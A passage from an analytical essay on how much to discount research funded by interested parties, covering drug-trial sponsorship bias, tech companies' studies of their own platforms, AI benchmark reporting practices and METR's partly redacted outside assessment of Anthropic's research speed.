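Companies could get more favourable results without any bias. A late-stage trial is expensive (SPIRIT 2025 quotes a median of $21.4 million for industry trials), so a company has good reason to test only drugs that it expects to work. Regulators also ask for particular comparisons. The FDA recommends testing a new antidepressant against a placebo as well as an existing treatment, and a placebo is easier to beat than a good drug. A university that compares two established drugs will less often find that one works better.

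Cochrane's figures do not separate these explanations from bias, because they compare trials of different treatments. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor, made by Wyeth, did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

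Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the alternatives was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its own maker was involved, which is about half the average advantage of 0.35. The drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, compared with an average of 24%. Involvement includes trials where an author only disclosed a tie to the company, but leaving those out lowers the 0.17 difference only to 0.15.

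Oostrom confirms that companies test more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. Neither practice can explain the 0.17 difference, because it comes from comparing trials of the same drugs. The placebo explanation also fails, because the sponsor's advantage was 55% of the average effect in comparisons with a placebo and 50% in comparisons between two active drugs. Timing explains a little of the difference. Companies tend to run their trials earlier, when a lucky result is most likely to lead to approval, and counting only trials after approval reduces the difference by 15%.

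Unpublished trials seem to explain much more of the sponsor's advantage than differences in trial design do. Publication depended strongly on how well the drug did in sponsored trials, but only weakly in trials without the maker's involvement. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the advantage by 20%. Many more must exist, because only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data. If the sample contains only one in four of the trials that were run, the advantage would fall by about 90%. That is a rough estimate, which assumes that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that have been found. Differences in dose, length and patients explained about 4% of the advantage, but the uncertainty is wide enough that they could account for nearly half.

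Psychiatric drugs may be an extreme case. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials from many areas of medicine. Each study compared trials within the same meta-analysis, which address the same question. The paper reports a ratio of odds ratios, where values below 1 mean that commercially funded trials show larger benefits. If independent trials found that a drug multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, a ratio of 0.88 would mean that commercial trials found about 0.70.

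The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the data are compatible with no effect. But the ratio was 1.06 among the studies that examined only whether a company had paid for the trial, and 0.88 among those that examined whether the funder could have influenced it. The second figure is an exaggeration of 12%, with an interval of 3% to 21%. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a much larger project by some of the same researchers, which has assembled 4,936 trials. Its preliminary ratio, from about a fifth of the data, is 0.90.

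Other research also suggests that control over a trial matters more than money alone. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* looked at 82 company-funded trials. The result favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder owned the data and the right to publish, and in 63% of the rest. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Neither study matched trials of the same treatment, so the differences may arise because companies keep tighter control over trials of their most promising drugs.

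An exaggeration of 5% or 12% could explain much or all of Cochrane's 27%, because many trials fall close to the line between success and failure. Suppose a treatment really multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.70, and independent trials are large enough to detect this 60% of the time. If sponsored trials of the same size exaggerate the effect by 7%, finding 0.65 on average, they will succeed 76% of the time, which is 27% more often. At the overall ratio of 0.95, they would succeed 72% of the time, so bias would account for about three-quarters of the gap and innocent explanations for the rest. But the uncertainty around 0.95 is wide enough that innocent explanations could account for anything from none of the gap to all of it.

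*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) concludes from this uncertainty that industry influence is not a distinct form of bias. It also points out that companies follow the rules on registration and reporting at least as well as publicly funded researchers do. A reader deciding how far to believe a sponsored trial can start from the pooled figure without settling the separate dispute over whether raters should mark a study down for its funding.

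### From the pooled figure to a likelihood ratio

Cochrane's 27% figure compares how often sponsored and independent studies are favourable. A likelihood ratio also depends on how many of the extra favourable results are false, which nobody knows. The harshest assumption is that all of them are false.

In the earlier count of 1,000 treatments, 200 work, and independent trials give 200 positive results, of which 160 are correct. Sponsored trials of the same treatments would give 254 positive results (200 × 1.27). If the extra 54 are all false, 160 of the 254 are correct, or 63%. In that case the false-positive rate rises from 5% to just under 12%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 6.8. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of the funding effect.

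| Estimate | How many times as often sponsored studies are favourable | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No funding effect | 1.00 | 16 | 80% |
| Cochrane, results | 1.27 | 6.8 | 63% |
| Cochrane, conclusions | 1.34 | 5.9 | 60% |
| Oostrom, significant results for the same drug pair | 1.43 | 5.1 | 56% |
| Cochrane, conclusions, top of the interval | 1.51 | 4.5 | 53% |

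If half of the extra 54 results were correct because companies choose better treatments to test, 187 of the 254 results would be correct, which would justify 74% confidence in any one of them.

The likelihood ratio depends on what share of treatments work. If half of them did, the same 27% would require a false-positive rate of 28%, and the ratio would be only 2.9. The reader's belief that the treatment works would still be 74%, compared with 94% after an independent trial. In both cases, the belief is about a fifth lower than it would be after an independent trial (1 − 1/1.27 = 21%).

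That is a moderate discount. Even on the harshest assumption, a favourable sponsored trial raises a 20% belief that a treatment works to 63%, so a reader who dismisses the trial because a company paid for it ignores most of the evidence it provides. None of these studies suggests that useless treatments get favourable sponsored trials more often than good ones do, so sponsorship is no reason to lower the belief below 20%.

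The figures apply to trials that mostly appeared in journals, with a named funder and a described method. They would apply to the code-review company if it had randomly assigned programmers to use the service, registered the trial and published a full report. Its white paper has one paragraph on method and no registration. An earlier calculation gave the white paper a ratio of 4, a little below the lowest figure in the table. The company's readers have no regulator's files they could use to check whether even that is too generous.

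## How far can technology companies' reports on their own products be trusted?

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because drug companies have to give regulators trial results even if no journal publishes them. Most software and AI companies have no such duty. They can run a study without registering it, then publish it in their own report or keep it private. They also often hold the only data. A university can test a drug without its maker's help, but nobody outside Meta can run an experiment across all of Facebook, and only the code-review company knows how many false alarms its service has raised across all its customers.

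There are few independent studies of the same products to compare with the companies' own, so it is hard to produce a figure like Cochrane's 27%. Researchers have had to rely on leaked documents, public records of who funded whom, and audits of published test results. These sources provide good evidence that companies can filter what readers see, and that some have, but much weaker evidence of how far the results are from the truth.

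### Four ways to shape the evidence

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies can mislead the public without fabricating anything. The paper collects examples but does not measure how typical they are.

The simplest way for a company to mislead the public about its products is to withhold an unwelcome result. Technology companies routinely analyse their users' behaviour, so they may come across harm more often than other industries do. Their researchers usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not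 to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

The alleged legal advice affects how a reader should interpret a company's silence. In Dye's model, readers give the benefit of the doubt to a company with nothing to disclose, and a company can deliberately get the same benefit by not measuring a harm.

Companies can also publish only the good news. Facebook's researchers have reported that its features help people grieve, live longer and vote. Each finding may be true, but together they are a selection. In another paper, Facebook employees reported a substantial fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts at once. But the company was responding to a surge during the 2020 protests, and hate speech peaked and then declined on all platforms in that period, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.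 Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no Facebook paper about an intervention that failed. An outsider therefore can't tell whether this was the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work, and the best result of several attempts is weaker evidence than the result of a single trial.

A company's design choices can bias a study even if the company reports it in full. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, rather than the usual 0.05 that they used for benefits to voter turnout. Meta's joint studies with outsiders on possible harms around the 2020 American election corrected for the number of comparisons, which makes significance harder to reach. In one of them, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the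 researchers called the effect not significant. The corrected result would still have counted as significant under the 0.1 threshold that Meta used for well-being.

Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the contrast does not prove that anyone picked thresholds to suit Meta. But it does change how much weight each result deserves. The correction multiplied the p-value by about five, which is roughly like requiring a p-value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. The table applies three thresholds to a test that has 80% power at 0.05.

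| Threshold | Power | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Belief in a benefit after a positive result, from 20% | Belief in a harm after a null result, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 88% | 8.8 | 69% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 16 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 59% | 59 | 94% | 29% |

A company that wanted to look good would use a lenient threshold for finding benefits and a strict one for finding harms. With those thresholds, both a reported benefit and a failure to find harm are weaker evidence than a reader would assume.

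A careful reader can see the thresholds, but some other choices are harder to spot. Many experiments on the harms of social media ask people to take a break for a few weeks. Depression or extremism that built up over years may not reverse in that time, and the participants' friends are still online. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to studying a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Twitter tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts, and found that sharing dropped meaningfully after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes reduced total sharing by much less.

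The fourth method is to fund selected academics. A company can find researchers whose honest views and usual methods tend to produce results it likes, and pay for their work without interfering. Their careers then advance faster than their colleagues' do. The company can also pay for sound research on causes of a problem other than its product, as Coca-Cola did with studies of inactivity and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing bad content, which directs attention to users rather than the platforms' design. Checking the methods of any one of these studies would not reveal the bias, because it comes from which studies get done.

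### Undisclosed ties in leading journals

The same four researchers then tried to measure how common such ties are. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals, and searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees. They counted a tie if it fell within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

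They found ties in 49% of the papers. Only 20% of all the papers revealed a tie anywhere, including through an author's listed employer, so about four in ten of the papers with ties were open about them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie, so that declaration should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a tie only from 49% to 42%.

Editors and reviewers had ties too. Among papers with an academic editor, 35% had one with a recent tie to a company, and the published papers disclosed none of these ties. Of the 82 reviewers who let journals print their names, 30% had ties. If anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate, about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with ties. The true figure may be higher, because public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that the editors listed on their CVs.

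The study defines ties broadly, however. A paper about Facebook counts as tied if one author wrote something with a Google employee three years earlier. The researchers had also publicly called industry influence a serious problem before they measured it, although their data are open. Unlike Cochrane's work on drug trials, the study did not compare the conclusions of tied and independent papers, so its results cannot be turned into a likelihood ratio. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the theory that money steers attention towards users, but researchers who already preferred to study users may have been more willing to work with the companies.

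### Who reports AI test results

AI developers usually support their claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A first-party score comes from the developer and a third-party score from somebody else. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and checked what information accompanied them.

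For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second result to check it against. The party reporting it was often an outside tester running a leaderboard. Only the developer had reported a score for 15.1% of pairs on benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but for just 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Repeating a reported test would be difficult, because reports leave out basic settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum length of its answer. In one audit, at least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of results. The fairest comparison covers 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported. On average, the developers' entries gave 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders' gave 16.6%. Some developers may have stated their settings in documents that the audit's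 records didn't capture, so the 0.0% figure may understate what they disclosed.

When several organisations scored the same model on the same benchmark by the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This doesn't show that developers inflate their scores, because the audit doesn't report whose were higher. The 5% threshold also makes no allowance for chance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model has an even chance on 40 of them and always gets the same result on the rest. Two honest runs will then differ by more than five tasks about a fifth of the time. Different settings probably explain more of the disagreements, but readers can't check that either.

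In two older incidents, companies published scores for their own products that were misleading in ways readers could not have detected from the scores alone. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research company Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that the two companies had agreed to keep this secret until the model's release. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

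Training on test questions is a real risk. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from a widely used test 57% of the time, well above chance. Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath questions, so the secrecy is a reason to give the score less weight but doesn't show that it was wrong. The secrecy also deprived readers of a warning they could have used at the time.

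In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and publicised a high rank on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Every score reported this way can be accurate even if no single model achieves them all. For example, if one version scores 80 in conversation and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 in conversation and 80 in coding, a company can advertise 80 in both.

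The code-review company could do the same by running its trial on a slower, more expensive version of the service than the one it sells. Suppose a reader whose belief has reached 50% thinks there is a one-in-four chance of this. If such a trial is no evidence about the version on sale, the belief in that case should be 20%, so overall it should fall to about 42% (0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%). The reader can easily ask the company which version it tested.

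### A vendor that disclosed its interest

Some companies have tried to make their reports more credible by disclosing more. In September 2026, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, three employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, published *IB²*, a benchmark that tested eleven systems on 128 office tasks, such as reading spreadsheets, charts and databases. They stated that their employer competes with some of the companies they ranked and that it had paid the full $245.99 of running costs. They also left Iterate's own products out.

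Leaving Iterate's own systems out of the ranking removes the most obvious temptation, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't remove the bias, because the team built the tasks while testing those systems. Wohnig and colleagues explain how the choice of tasks alone can decide a comparison. If two models can each solve half of all possible tasks, a test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails will make the first look far better. Tasks shaped around one firm's systems could similarly favour competitors' systems that resemble them, even if the firm isn't in the ranking.

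The scoring rules also affected the ranking. The team marked a task as failed when a system returned no usable answer. Excluding those cases would have moved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from fifth place to first. The lowest-ranked system, built from two GLM models, lost marks partly because it added prose around 23 answers when the rules asked for only data. The team had published that rule beforehand, but a customer with more tolerant software could have used most of those answers.

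The paper reports results that make its benchmark less impressive. Four of its seven groups of tasks were too easy to separate the best systems. The top two scores, 88.34 and 87.37, are too close to rank, and the evidence doesn't reliably separate any of the top nine. A firm that only wanted a marketing table had no reason to include these results, so they are more believable than the ranking. The authors also say that they gave the ranked companies no chance to reply, ran each system once, and kept the tasks secret. Secrecy keeps the tasks from leaking into training data, but it also prevents readers from checking the answers, and the authors acknowledge that their safeguards don't fully solve this problem.

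One result helps to explain the audit's concern about missing settings. The same model scored 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27 when the team ran it through three companies that host it. The first host rejected requests containing more than four images, and the second cut long answers short. Each score came from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a table listing only the model's name would not have shown why the scores differed. The paper doesn't name the third host because that company's terms of service prohibit benchmarking. Some technology companies write bans on publishing comparisons into their contracts, a restriction that drug makers can't usually impose on hospitals.

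This kind of disclosure lets readers judge how much to discount the numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers more accurate. The method is more useful than the ranking because others can apply it to a public set of tasks. This evidence supports the paper's main argument, that buyers should judge a whole deployed system and not a model, though that argument is also convenient for a firm that sells such systems.

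### An outside assessor with inside access

Another remedy is to have outsiders test the products. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that ongoing tests of AI capabilities take place outside the leading laboratories. They name METR, a nonprofit in California, among the groups that already do some of this work.

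In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

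METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

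METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the company removed key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

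These redactions differ from a seller's hidden trials because METR's staff saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it and took it into account. The company therefore could not use redaction to change their conclusions. METR also had the right to tell readers when its findings depended on something they couldn't see, and it published a table of what was missing. But readers can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence well, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers, like Goldman's novice, have to judge whether METR is a reliable expert.

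METR's record is reassuring on that point because it has criticised Anthropic before. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

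That second review revealed something outsiders could not have found. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

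It is harder than usual to tell whether Anthropic benefits more from reporting fast progress or slow progress. Faster progress may attract customers and investors, but it also implies more risk and could trigger the company's own safety commitments. METR's finding was higher than the figure Anthropic had published, so the company can't have been trying to exaggerate its speed. A reader who assumed that every company wants the biggest number would have lowered Anthropic's figure, moving it further from METR's.

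METR has interests of its own. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, and it acknowledges that these companies give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also disclosed in the assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These disclosures help readers, but METR still depends on the companies for access, which gives it a reason to be gentler than it otherwise might be.

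The terms on which outside reviewers see companies' evidence have changed quickly. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it worked unpaid but let Anthropic review and edit the summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a November review, METR's staff could see much more and had a right to report redactions. Counting redactions is a poor way to compare the two later reviews, because the October one had none but was based on much less evidence.

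Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic certainly knows the split, so under the earlier model of disclosure its silence should lower a reader's estimate of the share that goes to safety. The estimate should fall by less than the model implies, because a company might also want to hide the split from competitors, and a reader can't tell which reason applied.

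The code-review company could get much of the benefit of an outside assessment while revealing very little confidential information. An assessor with access to its records could publish how many trials the company ran and how many were positive, without describing the product or naming a customer. Readers would then know how many trials the white paper left out.

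## When should a commercial interest lower trust, and by how much?

Even if an outside assessor revealed how many trials the code-review company had run, the company would still profit from the service. Researchers disagree about whether a financial interest like this should lower a reader's trust further once the reader has examined a study's methods. Nearly all of them accept that sponsored studies favour their sponsors more often than other studies do.

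### Judging the methods alone

The argument for ignoring industry funding is partly practical. Conrad and Becker (2010), in *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, point out that manufacturers do most chemical safety testing, largely because regulators require it, and that new European rules were about to produce far more. If company funding is enough to discredit a study, the extra testing can't make anyone more confident that a chemical is safe. They also note that researchers with government or charity funding can be biased. They therefore want criteria that anyone can apply to any study. They write that treating industry funding as a mark against a study would be "antithetical to science". In their view, a question about funding should only prompt a reader to apply the criteria.

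Conrad and Becker combined five existing lists into ten criteria. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (Elliott, 2013) sorts them by what a reader can learn from them.

| What the criteria bear on | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | A clear aim and a suitable design; peer review; outside review of the research programme |
| Whether anyone guarded against bias | The lead researcher's legal right to publish, analyse the data and control the design; advance registration; pay that doesn't depend on the result |
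| Whether other people can check | Public data and methods |
| Both of the last two | Disclosure of funding; disclosure of academics paid to lend their names; clarity about whether a contract laboratory or a university did the work |

The code-review white paper meets hardly any of these, so a reader could mark it down heavily without ever mentioning money.

Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, of McMaster University, make a similar case for medicine in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024). They argue that drug companies hire contract research organisations to monitor procedures at each hospital, which academics often can't afford, and expect regulators to go through the results. Industry trials, as Cochrane also found, do no worse than others on the standard checks. A reviewer who rates every industry trial as having a high risk of bias is therefore marking down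 some of the best-run trials for faults they don't have.

Lima and his colleagues call vested interests the largest threat to the trustworthiness of industry-funded studies. They advise readers to rely on the methods and results rather than the authors' discussion, to be careful with small effects and subgroups, and to ask which results might be missing. They also warn about poor comparators and composite outcomes. A composite outcome combines several events, such as deaths and hospital visits, so a fall in the minor event can look like a fall in the serious one. Readers who follow this advice use a study's funding to decide how closely to examine it.

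### Counting the money as well

Elliott, a philosopher of science, objects that only one of Conrad and Becker's ten criteria, a suitable design, is part of what makes a study credible. The others only tend to accompany credibility, and even design is hard to judge directly. Conrad and Becker suggest, for example, looking for good laboratory practice, a set of rules that regulators introduced after companies submitted fabricated data. A laboratory that follows these rules has done what it says it did, but it may still have tested the chemical on a strain of animal that is unusually resistant to it. The approved protocols often leave researchers some choice of strain, dose and statistical method.

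Regulators have too many studies to examine each in depth, so they rely on indirect signs of reliability. Elliott argues that if they accept signs with little evidence behind them, they have no good reason to exclude funding source, which has more evidence behind it. He cites a comparison of studies of four worrying industrial chemicals. Of 43 studies with industry funding, 6 (14%) found evidence of harm, compared with 71 of 118 (60%) with other funding. The studies were not matched for design, and Elliott accepts that academics may be more eager to publish when they find harm, so the whole gap can't be attributed to bias.

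He also argues that readers often can't detect the influence of money by reading the study. Richard Smith, who used to edit the *BMJ*, admitted that expert reviewers could hardly keep up with the ways companies designed trials to get the results they wanted. If specialists working for a leading journal can't find a trick, a reader who spends an hour trying to judge the methods won't find it either, and will end up trusting them.

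But Elliott doesn't want readers to suspect everything a company pays for, which would include well over half of all research and development. He looks for three conditions that were present in almost every notorious case, from tobacco to climate change:

1. The findings are ambiguous or hard to establish.
2. Somebody has a strong incentive to influence them in a way that damages the research.
3. That person or institution has the opportunity to do so.

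The second condition excludes many cases. A company developing a transistor or a battery has a strong incentive to get the science right, because customers will notice if the product fails. It has less incentive to be accurate about whether the battery's chemicals cause cancer after twenty years, because customers will probably never trace an illness back to the battery. In a paper with David Resnik, Elliott also suggested looking at the sponsor's record of influencing research and at whether anyone oversees the work.

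A problem with his closing advice, to use as many potentially helpful criteria as possible, is that the criteria overlap. Registration matters because it exposes missing trials, and funding matters partly because companies leave trials out. A reader who marks a study down both for being unregistered and for being sponsored may be counting the same concern twice.

### Two editorials in Cochrane

Cochrane has a tool for rating each trial's risk of bias under six headings. In 2013 it published two editorials that clearly set out the arguments for and against adding funding as another heading.

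In *Why the Cochrane Risk of Bias Tool Should Include Funding Source as a Standard Item*, Lisa Bero, who co-wrote Cochrane's review of the funding effect, gave five reasons for the change. Funding fits the definition of a bias. Studies have measured its effect. The tool's existing headings don't capture that effect. Those headings already overlap, so overlap is no reason to leave funding out. And when companies have paid for every trial in a field, funding can bias the whole field, and comparing the trials with each other would not reveal it. Bero thought opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every way money distorts a trial and measure each one perfectly.

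In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, slides for a Cochrane symposium, the medical statistician Jonathan Sterne (2013) said there was little evidence that companies' trials were more likely to have flawed methods or be fraudulent. Sterne attributed the trouble mainly to selective reporting, unpublished trials and the choice of comparator. For example, Sterne saw little sense in rating the published trials of the flu drug Tamiflu as biased, because the bias was in the meta-analysis, the calculation that combines the trials, which almost certainly left out the negative ones. On this view, a company's interest is a reason to search harder for missing results and look closely at the comparators, but not to dismiss the evidence.

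Sterne also used the painkiller Vioxx as an example. Its maker, Merck, paid for a large trial comparing it with an older drug, naproxen. The 2000 report showed fewer stomach problems with Vioxx but five times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). The 13 principal authors, 11 with financial ties to Merck and two employed there, suggested that naproxen protects the heart.

A reader could have tested that suggestion with simple arithmetic. If Vioxx did no harm, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks (1 − 1/5). Aspirin, which doctors prescribe for that purpose, prevents about a third. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, naproxen would have had to prevent 41%. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after some 80 million people had taken it. Sterne said the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face".

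The case supports Lima's advice to read the results and not the discussion. It also slightly supports Bero's position. A trial against a placebo would have shown whether Vioxx itself raised the risk, so the choice of comparator left room for the paper's explanation. Sterne thinks Merck's interests probably influenced that choice. A reader who had kept the funding in mind would have had more reason to do the division.

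### Counting the same fault twice

Bero and Sterne mostly agree on the facts. Sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often, yet they do no worse on the standard checks, so the checks must be missing something. Bero wanted to add a heading for it, while Sterne wanted reviewers to look for it and called for a much better tool to help them. They disagree about whether knowing the funder is still informative after that search.

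A funder's name matters less once a reader knows how a study was done, just as the authority of Yudkowsky's geologist counted for little once a listener had followed the argument. Money affects a published result only through what people do, such as choosing a weak comparator, measuring many outcomes, leaving trials out or wording a conclusion generously. A reader who knew everything they had done would learn nothing more from the funder's name, so the name is evidence only about the things the reader doesn't know.

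The mistake is easier to see with numbers. On the harshest reading of the pooled medical figure, about 12% of useless treatments get a favourable sponsored trial. Luck accounts for 5 percentage points and the sponsor's influence for the other 7. Nobody knows how those 7 points divide, but suppose weak comparators cause 4 and unpublished trials cause 3. If the trial has 80% power and the prior probability that the treatment works is 20%, three readers of the same favourable trial should reach different beliefs.

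| What the reader has checked | Chance of a favourable trial if the treatment is useless | Likelihood ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only who paid | 12% | 6.7 | 63% |
| The comparator, which is fair | 8% | 10 | 71% |
| The comparator, and that no trials are missing | 5% | 16 | 80% |

A reader who confirms that the comparator is fair and then applies the whole pooled discount ends at 63% instead of 71%, because part of that discount is for a weak comparator the trial didn't have. If the comparator had been weak, taking something off for that and then applying the full funding discount would have counted it twice. The opposite mistake is to find the comparator fair and go up to 80%, as if that also ruled out missing trials.

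How much of the information in the funding source remains useful after a careful reading of the report therefore depends on where the bias usually comes from. Oostrom's work on psychiatric drugs suggests that most of it does, because unpublished trials seemed to matter far more than trial design. This favours Bero for a reader who has a single report and no list of trials, and Sterne for a reviewer who has gone through the registries and the regulator's files.

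Nejstgaard and colleagues are testing this more directly in their larger project on trial funding. They are adjusting the gap between commercially funded and other trials for each trial's risk-of-bias ratings and size. If the gap disappeared after adjustment, knowing who funded a trial would add no information beyond the ratings. The gap will probably remain, because sponsored trials score no worse on most of those ratings. So far the team has released only a preliminary figure, which doesn't settle the question.

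*Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, a review of published comments, reports a complaint from Roseman similar to Bero's, that industry could influence results in ways the existing headings did not fully capture. Other Cochrane researchers have looked for a practical compromise. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, by Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, describes a separate form on which reviewers record whether they have a "notable concern" about a trial's funders or researchers, and how good their information was. Slides for the tool distinguish a notable concern from a risk of bias. Reviewers can then repeat their analysis without the trials of concern and see whether the answer changes.

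This avoids double counting, because nobody adds the concern to the rating. But it can't help when every trial is of concern, which was Bero's fifth reason, because removing them all leaves nothing to analyse. The reader then has to estimate how much to take off again.

### How large the discount should be

A reader of the code-review white paper can build the estimate from three quantities. The first is how likely a company with a useless service is to make use of any freedom it has. This grows with its stake. The second is how often using that freedom would turn a failed trial into a favourable one. The third is the share of those choices that the reader can't inspect. Multiplied together, they give the extra chance that a useless service leads to a favourable paper:

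extra chance = P(company uses its freedom) × P(freedom rescues a failed trial) × share that stays hidden

The likelihood ratio is then 0.80 / (0.05 + extra chance). If 60% of such companies would use their freedom, if doing so would rescue a quarter of their trials, and if the reader can check nothing, the extra chance is 15%. The ratio is 4, the same figure used for this white paper so far.

These quantities correspond roughly to Elliott's three conditions. Because they are multiplied together, if any one is zero, the extra chance is zero and the seller's evidence deserves as much trust as a neutral party's.

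How much a commercial interest should lower trust depends on how much the company would gain if people believed a false claim, which may be much less than its total sales. If a white paper falsely said that a code review service reviews a change in under ten seconds, customers would find out on the first day, and the company would gain little. But a false claim that the service reduces defects could earn money for years, because customers never see how many defects they would have had without it.

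A commercial interest should lower trust more when the company can choose its own methods. A company that runs its own trial picks the teams, the kinds of defect and the length. If a customer fixed all of these in advance, the company might be able to rescue only 5% of failed trials instead of 25%. The extra chance would fall to 3%, the ratio would rise to 10 and the reader's belief would rise to 71%, although the company would have just as much at stake.

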